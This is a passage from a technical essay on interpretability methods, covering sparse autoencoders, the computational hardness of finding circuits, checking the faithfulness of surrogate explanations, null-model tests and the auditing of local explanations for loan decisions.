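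Sparse coding, the traditional approach, replaces the count of active features with the sum of their absolute strengths, as the lasso does. The usual algorithms, described in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), repeatedly adjust these strengths and shrink them towards zero, which takes many steps for every activation.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces these steps with one pass through a trained encoder:

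$$s = \sigma(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = D s + c.$$

The matrix $W$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$ are learned together with the dictionary, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. In many SAEs, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and the training objective penalises the sum of the strengths. In others, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, which resembles a single step of iterative hard thresholding, except that $W$ is learned.

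Researchers call the loss from this shortcut the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation. O'Neill and colleagues proved that an encoder with one linear layer and a simple non-linearity cannot do this when two or more features can be active at once, even under conditions where other algorithms recover the correct code.

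An encoder that sets negative values to zero illustrates the reason. Suppose there are 16 features in 8 dimensions, and any two can be active together with any positive strengths.

1. If features $i$ and $j$ have strengths $p$ and $q$, the activation is $x = p\,d_i + q\,d_j$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their directions. Unit $i$ of the encoder receives $p\,(w_i \cdot d_i) + q\,(w_i \cdot d_j) + b_i$, where $w_i$ is its row of $W$.
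2. This has to equal $p$ whatever the values of $p$ and $q$. So $w_i \cdot d_i$ must be 1, and $w_i \cdot d_j$ and $b_i$ must be 0.
3. Since this holds for every pair of features, $WD$ must be the 16 × 16 identity matrix, which has rank 16. But $x$ has only 8 dimensions, so the rank of $WD$ is at most 8.

The encoder therefore has to confuse some features with others. The argument applies even when an efficient search would succeed, so NP-hardness isn't the cause. The proof doesn't establish how large the errors are.

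### How much the encoder loses

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They matched each true feature to a learned one and averaged the correlations between their strengths. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the SAE. When the methods received the true dictionary, starting an iterative search from the SAE's code worked best. The gap was wider with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

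The results on GPT-2 Small are harder to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues compared an SAE, an encoder with an additional hidden layer, and an iterative search with 100 steps per batch. To score interpretability, they had GPT-4o describe a feature from the text that activated it most, then tested whether a second copy could use the description to predict which new examples would activate the feature.

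| Method | Normalised error | Active features per token | Median interpretability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | About 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Iterative search | 0.070 | 18.6 | About 0.6 |

The larger encoder had a 10% lower error than the SAE with 13% fewer active features, so the SAE was not Pareto-optimal. The iterative search used about half as many active features as the SAE but had a higher error, so neither was better on both measures. (None of the search's feature strengths was exactly zero, so its count ignores those below $10^{-5}$.) O'Neill and colleagues say they did not optimise the search for this scale, so these figures probably understate what it can achieve. Each method also learned its own dictionary, so the differences cannot be attributed to the encoder alone.

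A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it imitates the layer's computation rather than only describing an activation. Replacing layers of a model with transcoders produces a replacement model, whose intermediate steps are sparse features that researchers can try to interpret. Choosing which features are active is as hard as it is for an SAE, and one encoder pass again replaces the search.

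In a replacement model, each layer's errors affect the layers after it, so a low error in every layer doesn't guarantee a faithful model. If each of 12 replacements left the model's next word unchanged 97% of the time, and their failures were independent, the whole replacement model would agree with the original only about 69% of the time. Researchers should measure this agreement directly. For a single prompt, they can also add each layer's error back as a constant, which makes the output match exactly, but then part of the explanation consists of error terms that nobody can interpret.

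### Why small circuits are hard to find

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that preserves some behaviour when everything outside it is switched off. The components may be neurons, the connections between them, or attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible circuits even at this coarse level.

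A reduction from vertex cover shows why finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard. The reduction turns a graph of points and links into a neural network with one unit for each point, one for each link, and an output unit. On the chosen input, every point unit fires. A link unit fires if the unit for at least one of its endpoints does, and the output unit fires only if every link unit does.

To preserve the output, a circuit must keep the output unit, all the link units and at least one end of each link. The points it keeps therefore form a vertex cover, so the smallest circuit contains the smallest cover. Testing a circuit takes a single pass through the network, so the difficulty is entirely in searching for the smallest one.

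*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of this search. Its hardness proofs also use reductions, including some from the problem of finding a large group of mutually linked points. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) gives a stronger result for networks with feedback. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP. Even simulating a network with feedback can be PSPACE-hard. The difficulty of simulation doesn't apply to a single pass through a language model, which is easy to compute.

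### Guarantees that a search can achieve

Some weaker goals are tractable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) credits Adolfi and colleagues with an algorithm for finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a working circuit with at least one component whose removal would break it. Suppose the 1,024 heads are put in any order. The circuit with no heads fails and the circuit with all of them works, so at some point in the order, adding a single head turns a failing circuit into a working one. Binary search finds such a point in ten tests. But if that point is head 700, the circuit contains 700 heads, and only the last one added is guaranteed to be necessary.

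A greedy search instead removes each component in turn and restores it if the behaviour breaks. This takes 1,024 tests for 1,024 heads, but some of the heads it keeps may be unnecessary. Suppose head A only suppresses an error from head B. If the search tests A first, it has to keep A. It then removes B, and A is no longer needed.

Repeating the pass until no single removal works solves this problem and gives a locally minimal circuit, but it can take up to about 525,000 tests. Butler and colleagues needed 1.7 seconds to test a set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 120 questions. At that speed, one greedy pass would take half an hour, and repeated passes could take up to ten days.

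A locally minimal circuit can still be larger than necessary. If two heads cause errors that cancel out, removing either one breaks the behaviour, but removing both does not. The circuit's size can also depend on the order in which the search tests heads. Suppose the behaviour needs either head A or both B and C. A search that tests A first removes it and ends up with B and C, although A alone would have been enough.

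### Circuits by gradient descent and regression

Gradient-based methods adjust all components at once. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* gives each connection a strength between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to turn most of them off while keeping the output close to the full model's. Mixed-integer solvers relax on/off choices in a similar way, but they calculate a lower bound. Gradient descent provides no such bound, so it cannot certify that a circuit is close to the smallest.

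The method found circuits in Code Llama-13B that matched the full model's performance while using less than 0.04% of the model's connections. Nobody knows whether much smaller circuits would have done as well. The correct circuits were known for two small transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from known algorithms, and the method recovered those circuits exactly.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, which uses sparse regression to infer the connections from recorded activations, without switching off any part of the model. The computation required grows with the square of both the number of locations in the model and the number of neurons at each. Ten locations with 1,000 neurons each have 45 million possible connections. Whether CircuitLasso takes less computation than EAP-IG, a leading method based on interventions,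 depends partly on how many locations the researcher includes.

Regression on recorded activations can also select the wrong neurons. In the loan example, credit limit was correlated with both income and savings, so K-LASSO selected it even though the lender's model ignored it. A circuit search could make the same mistake with a neuron that is correlated with several real causes. Switching the neuron off would reveal the error.

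Butler and colleagues took 96 attention heads from three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switched off random subsets of them 5,000 times, and recorded the model's accuracy on history questions each time. They then used ProxySPEX to fit a surrogate to the results, and an integer program to choose which heads to keep. Collecting the data took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

The heads they chose gave higher accuracy on new questions than those chosen by a lasso surrogate or the best of 5,000 random subsets, at all three circuit sizes and in early, middle and late layers. Each accuracy has a standard error of up to five percentage points because the test had only 111 questions, so the consistency of the result is better evidence than any single comparison.

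### Models with smaller circuits

Researchers can also train a model to have smaller circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains language models in which most of the weights are zero. At the same task loss, a sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted text equally well. Replacing every neuron outside a circuit with its average activation preserved performance on the task, while deleting the circuit's few nodes severely damaged it.

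This makes the search easier, but it explains a different model, so a bank that already uses a dense model would have to replace it to benefit. An exhaustive search is also infeasible for networks of this size, so the 16-fold difference compares the smallest circuits the researchers found, which may not be the smallest that exist.

The smallest circuit may not be the only explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have redundant pathways, each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. If two separate groups of five heads can each do a task, both are smallest circuits, and a search that returns one won't reveal the other. Removing the first group and searching again would find the second.

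## Checking a surrogate that may not be optimal

A surrogate can be unfaithful for four reasons: its family may be unable to express $f$, its budget may be too tight, the search may have missed the best member of the family, or the sample may have been too small. A better solver corrects only a failed search, so the analyst should find the source of the error before switching to one.

### Finding the source of the error

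Suppose a heuristic has produced a five-feature linear surrogate, and the analyst measures everything in mean squared error. She needs four numbers:

1. She fits a linear model with all the features to her sample. Its error is 0.09.
2. She runs an exact solver for as long as she can afford. It proves that no five-feature surrogate has an error below 0.11 on this sample.
3. She computes the error of the heuristic's surrogate on the same sample, which is 0.12.
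4. She computes the error of that surrogate on fresh queries, which is 0.15.

The differences between these numbers show how much each fault contributes.

| Source | Share of the error | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family | 0.09 | Interactions, a tree, or a smaller region |
| Budget | 0.02 to 0.03 | More features |
| Search | At most 0.01 | A better solver |
| Sample | 0.03 | More queries |

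The errors due to the feature budget and the search are given as ranges because the exact sample error of the best five-feature surrogate is unknown, but lies between 0.11 and 0.12. A perfect solver could lower the sample error by at most 0.01, while the choice of surrogate family accounts for more than half of the total error.

Fitting the surrogate to more queries would probably lower its error on fresh queries by less than the full 0.03. As the sample grows, the surrogate stops fitting chance patterns, so its error on the sample rises while its error on fresh queries falls. For least squares with a fixed set of features, the rise and the fall are about equal, which would leave the error on fresh queries at around 0.135.

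The subtraction is also useful only if the fresh error is estimated precisely enough. If the squared errors again have a standard deviation of 0.3, a gap of 0.03 is about three standard errors with 1,000 fresh queries, but only one with 100. The solver and the heuristic must also work under the same constraints, which they did not when LIME beat the anchored surrogates on fidelity.

With trees, the distinction between family and budget mostly disappears. A tree of unlimited depth can reproduce $f$ on any finite sample of yes-or-no inputs, so the first number is always zero, and any error that remains after a perfect search comes from the budget. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't separate the two. It recommends reporting the lowest error that any permitted explanation can reach, which it calls the residual risk.

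Reducing one source of error can increase another. *LIMIS* attributes the low fidelity of local surrogates largely to the limited capacity of simple models. Its method still uses a simple model as the surrogate, but trains a neural network to choose which examples the surrogate should fit, using fidelity as the reward. This helps the surrogate fit the behaviour that matters near $x$, but fidelity drops again if the network selects too few examples.

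### When there is no certificate

Without a lower bound, the analyst can't easily tell whether a surrogate is poor because the search failed or because the model family is unsuitable. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes this point about rule lists and trees, where a greedy method might use 200 conditions when five would be equally accurate.

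For linear surrogates, the sample error of the model with all the features is always a crude lower bound on the sample error of any five-feature surrogate. In the example, an imperfect search therefore adds at most 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03 to the error. This bound is useless if there are as many features as queries, because the full model then usually fits the sample perfectly.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* suggests comparing heuristics with known optima on smaller instances. For a model with 644 features, the analyst might keep 40 and find the best surrogate that uses only those, which takes at most 658,008 fits for a budget of five features. She should keep the features that the heuristic selected and those most correlated with them, because heuristics tend to fail when features are correlated. Any surrogate she finds this way is also valid for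 the full problem, so if it beats the heuristic's surrogate, the heuristic missed the optimum. Otherwise, the heuristic may still have missed it, because the best surrogate may use a feature she left out.

Running several heuristics takes little compute, but their agreement is weak evidence that the surrogate is optimal. In the example with income, savings and credit limit, K-LASSO, forward selection and iterative hard thresholding all selected the same wrong pair. A swap test would have revealed the mistake. In this test, the analyst replaces each selected feature in turn with each unselected one and refits the weights, which takes 475 fits for five features out of 100. In the example, a single swap, replacing credit limit with savings, gives the perfect surrogate.

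Restarts are useful for methods whose result depends on the starting point. If 20 independent random starts all end at the same surrogate, the analyst can be 95% confident that any other result comes up in fewer than about 14% of starts. The analyst would almost certainly miss a better surrogate that the method reaches once in a thousand starts.

An analyst can also test the method on a function whose right answer she knows. *LIMIS* does this with three artificial functions of eleven features, each of which follows one linear rule in part of the input space and a different rule elsewhere. Because the rules are known, the test measures how far each method's local weights are from the true ones. LIME failed to recover the true weights because its distance measure treats all features alike, whether or not they determine which rule applies. The analyst can likewise label her own sampled inputs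 with a known five-feature function and check whether her heuristic finds it.

### Several surrogates may be equally good

Suppose the solver proves that the best surrogate for the loan model uses income, debts and missed payments, with an error of 0.120. Replacing income with the applicant's credit limit at another bank raises the error to 0.121. The proof is correct, but it is a poor basis for telling the applicant that her income, rather than her credit limit, was the reason for the decision.

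Statisticians call a set of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as all models whose training loss is below a chosen threshold, and traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents the first method to list the whole set for sparse trees on real datasets. Like the exact tree solvers, the method uses bounds to discard large parts of the search space. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), equally accurate surrogates for the same system can give completely conflicting accounts of which features matter.

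The outputs of two surrogates can differ more when their errors are larger. If each has a mean squared error of 0.15 against $f$, the mean squared difference between them can be as high as 0.60. If each has an error of 0.01, the difference can't exceed 0.04. Surrogates with similarly low errors must therefore give similar outputs on the tested inputs, although they may use different features.

The analyst can find out which features are replaceable without the full list by excluding one feature at a time and solving again. If excluding missed payments raises the solver's lower bound to 0.18, every surrogate within the budget that has an error below 0.18 uses missed payments. This holds even if she never finds the optimum. If excluding income barely changes the error, she should report that income and credit limit are interchangeable on this sample.

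She can also decide between them by querying $f$ on applicants with a high income and a low credit limit, or the reverse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that adding queries can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. Its example is a network in which two internal nodes, A and B, copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is on. A circuit with A alone, one with B alone and one with both all reproduce the output. But if a researcher forces A on when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with B alone predicts 0. Forcing B on rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes passes every test, so the two smallest explanations are incomplete.

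For the loan model, such applicants may hardly exist. The answer then shows what $f$ computes, but only on inputs outside the distribution the analyst used to measure fidelity.

### Testing against a null case

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested thousands of regions and didn't correct for the fact that some would appear to respond by chance.

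*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that explanations of AI models need the same safeguards as other statistical estimates, including measures of uncertainty and tests against a suitable null case. A null case is a system that lacks the mechanism the explanation claims to have found, such as the same network with random weights. The test works like this:

1. Apply the explanation method to the real model and record a score, $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as accuracy.
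2. Randomise the model $B$ times, and apply the whole method again to each randomised version.
3. Compute
$$\hat p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of randomised models that score at least } T_{\text{obs}})}{B + 1}.$$

A small $\hat p$ means that randomised models rarely do as well. With $B = 20$ randomised models, the smallest possible $\hat p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just low enough to meet the usual 5% threshold.

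The paper demonstrates the test on probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property of a text from a network's activations. On film reviews, probes of every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment much better than chance. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

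A third test measured how well the coordinates of places could be predicted from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The model's input embeddings, which represent each token before any layer has processed it, already explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had improved the predictions in this case.

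A failed test rules out the claim that the trained layers computed the information, but the information may still be present. The paper points out that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the embeddings and remains after random layers process them.

To check whether a black-box surrogate's fit is due to luck, the analyst can shuffle the outputs of $f$ among the sampled inputs and rerun the whole search. Randomising the network would not test this, because a randomised network is still a function that a surrogate can imitate faithfully, so high fidelity to it is not a false positive. With 100 independent features, the best five-feature surrogate would explain more than a quarter of the variance of the shuffled outputs from 100 queries, but only about 0.5% from 5,000 queries. Testing the surrogate on fresh queries also exposes a lucky fit, so shuffling is most useful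 when further queries are hard to obtain.

Randomised models are a useful comparison when the claim is about what the model learned. Suppose income gets the largest weight in the surrogate for the bank's model, and also in surrogates for networks trained on shuffled repayment records. The weight may then come from how the bank codes income rather than from any pattern in who repays. This test requires access to the training process or the weights, so an analyst who can only query the model can't run it.

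### What an outsider can check

All these checks assume that the analyst can query $f$ freely. A refused applicant or a consumer group that collects refusal letters can't. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many decisions such an outsider would need to audit the explanations.

In this setting, the lender provides a decision and a local explanation for each of $n$ applicants drawn at random from the population. Each explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple classifier that is supposed to match $f$ inside it. The explanation's local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the classifier and $f$ disagree. The auditor wants to estimate how many applicants received a bad explanation, meaning one with a local loss of at least $\gamma$. She sees only the $n$ applicants and the decision and explanation each one received.

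To check one explanation, she needs other applicants who fall inside its region. The important quantity is therefore the locality $\lambda$, the smallest share of the population that any region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an auditing method that needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

applicants, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\epsilon_1$ is the relative tolerance on the threshold $\gamma$, and $\epsilon_2$ is the tolerance on the estimated share of bad explanations. If every region contains at least 1% of applicants and $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_1$ are both 0.1, the second term is already a million.

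They also prove that no method can do much better as $\lambda$ shrinks. If the number of applicants is well below $1/\lambda$, every auditing method misjudges some model and set of explanations with probability at least one third. This is because models with different shares of bad explanations can make the same decisions for everyone the auditor sees.

Regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and $f$ gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. If a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere uses a ball as its region, then either its local loss is at least 1/6 or the ball covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 40 dimensions, that upper limit is about one data point in $4 \times 10^{18}$.

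Anchors are easier to audit on tabular data with few features because the method looks for rules with high coverage. If an anchor covers 5% of applicants, it should apply to about 50 of 1,000 people who receive refusal letters. Those 50 cases are enough to estimate a precision of 95% with a standard error of about three percentage points.

An auditor who can query $f$ can generate inputs in a region herself instead of waiting for applicants to turn up there. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing high-dimensional models requires a third party with more access than applicants have. Query access alone may not be enough, because a lender could fool such an auditor the same way it could fool LIME. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also stress that passing the audit is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can match $f$ locally and still mislead.

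Even an accurate explanation may convey little about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models that the recipient considers possible and that give the observed prediction at $x$. They call an explanation informative if it narrows these models to a less complex set, measured by how well the set can fit random noise. By this standard, the slope of $f$ at $x$ is uninformative if $f$ could be any differentiable function, because $f$ could still take almost any value a short distance away. Anchors are uninformative if $f$ could be a decision tree of any size.

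Both become informative if the recipient also knows that $f$ is simple enough, for example, that its slope changes slowly or that the tree is shallow. The provider can instead attest that an explanation holds throughout a stated region. The lender should state where a local surrogate applies and how faithful it is there, because the weights alone may rule out few possibilities for $f$.

### Whether to use a surrogate at all

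Rudin objects to using surrogates to explain complex models. She argues that an explanation can't be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and the user can't know which ones. When something goes wrong, there are two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

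A surrogate can also match the model's predictions while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to depend non-linearly on age and criminal history, and may not depend on race except through its correlation with those two features. Credit limit entered the loan surrogate in a similar way.

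For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends training an interpretable model on the real outcomes from the start. She argues that this often loses no accuracy when the features are meaningful. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 competition on credit data, organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well. Rudin suspects such cases are common, because a large enough Rashomon set probably includes a simple model.

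Rudin's alternative also requires an intractable search. Finding the best small rule list or tree for real outcomes is the same kind of problem as finding the best surrogate, and she lists it among the main challenges for the field. However, failing to find the best one has milder consequences. A suboptimal interpretable model predicts less accurately, but people can still see exactly how it reaches its decisions, whereas a suboptimal surrogate misdescribes the complex model, which keeps making the same decisions.

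One reply is that $f$ can't always be replaced. A regulator or researcher often has to study a model that someone else built. Even if the bank replaces its model, it can't use the new one to explain why the old one refused an applicant.

The analyst can also measure how often a surrogate disagrees with $f$. If they disagree on 50 of 1,000 fresh queries, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 6.5% on the distribution she tested. She can check the refused applicant's own case with a single query. The measured rate answers part of Rudin's objection, since the error rate is no longer unknown, but it doesn't show that the surrogate uses the same features as $f$. To check that, the analyst has to change one feature at a time and watch the output, which outsiders can't do with a proprietary tool.

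*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) takes a position between these views, arguing that approximate models can be extremely useful to people who know where they are reliable and where they break down, but can mislead people who don't. In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) similarly defends approximations when their limits are stated and they are tested empirically. Oh is concerned with scientific research, where someone can go on to test a hypothesis that a surrogate suggests, but there is no such later test when a surrogate is used to explain a refusal to an applicant.

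*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations can help people even if they don't reproduce the model's reasoning. In one study it cites, radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when the AI system highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. But highlighted regions are not surrogates in the sense of simple models fitted to a complex one, and in another study the paper cites, explanations made the joint performance of people and AI worse. The benefit therefore has to be tested for each use.

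Rudin also proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The bank could do this with the tools it already needs for surrogates, by fitting small models to actual repayments instead of to the outputs of $f$. If one of them predicts repayment as well as $f$ does, the bank has little reason to keep $f$ and explain it with a surrogate.
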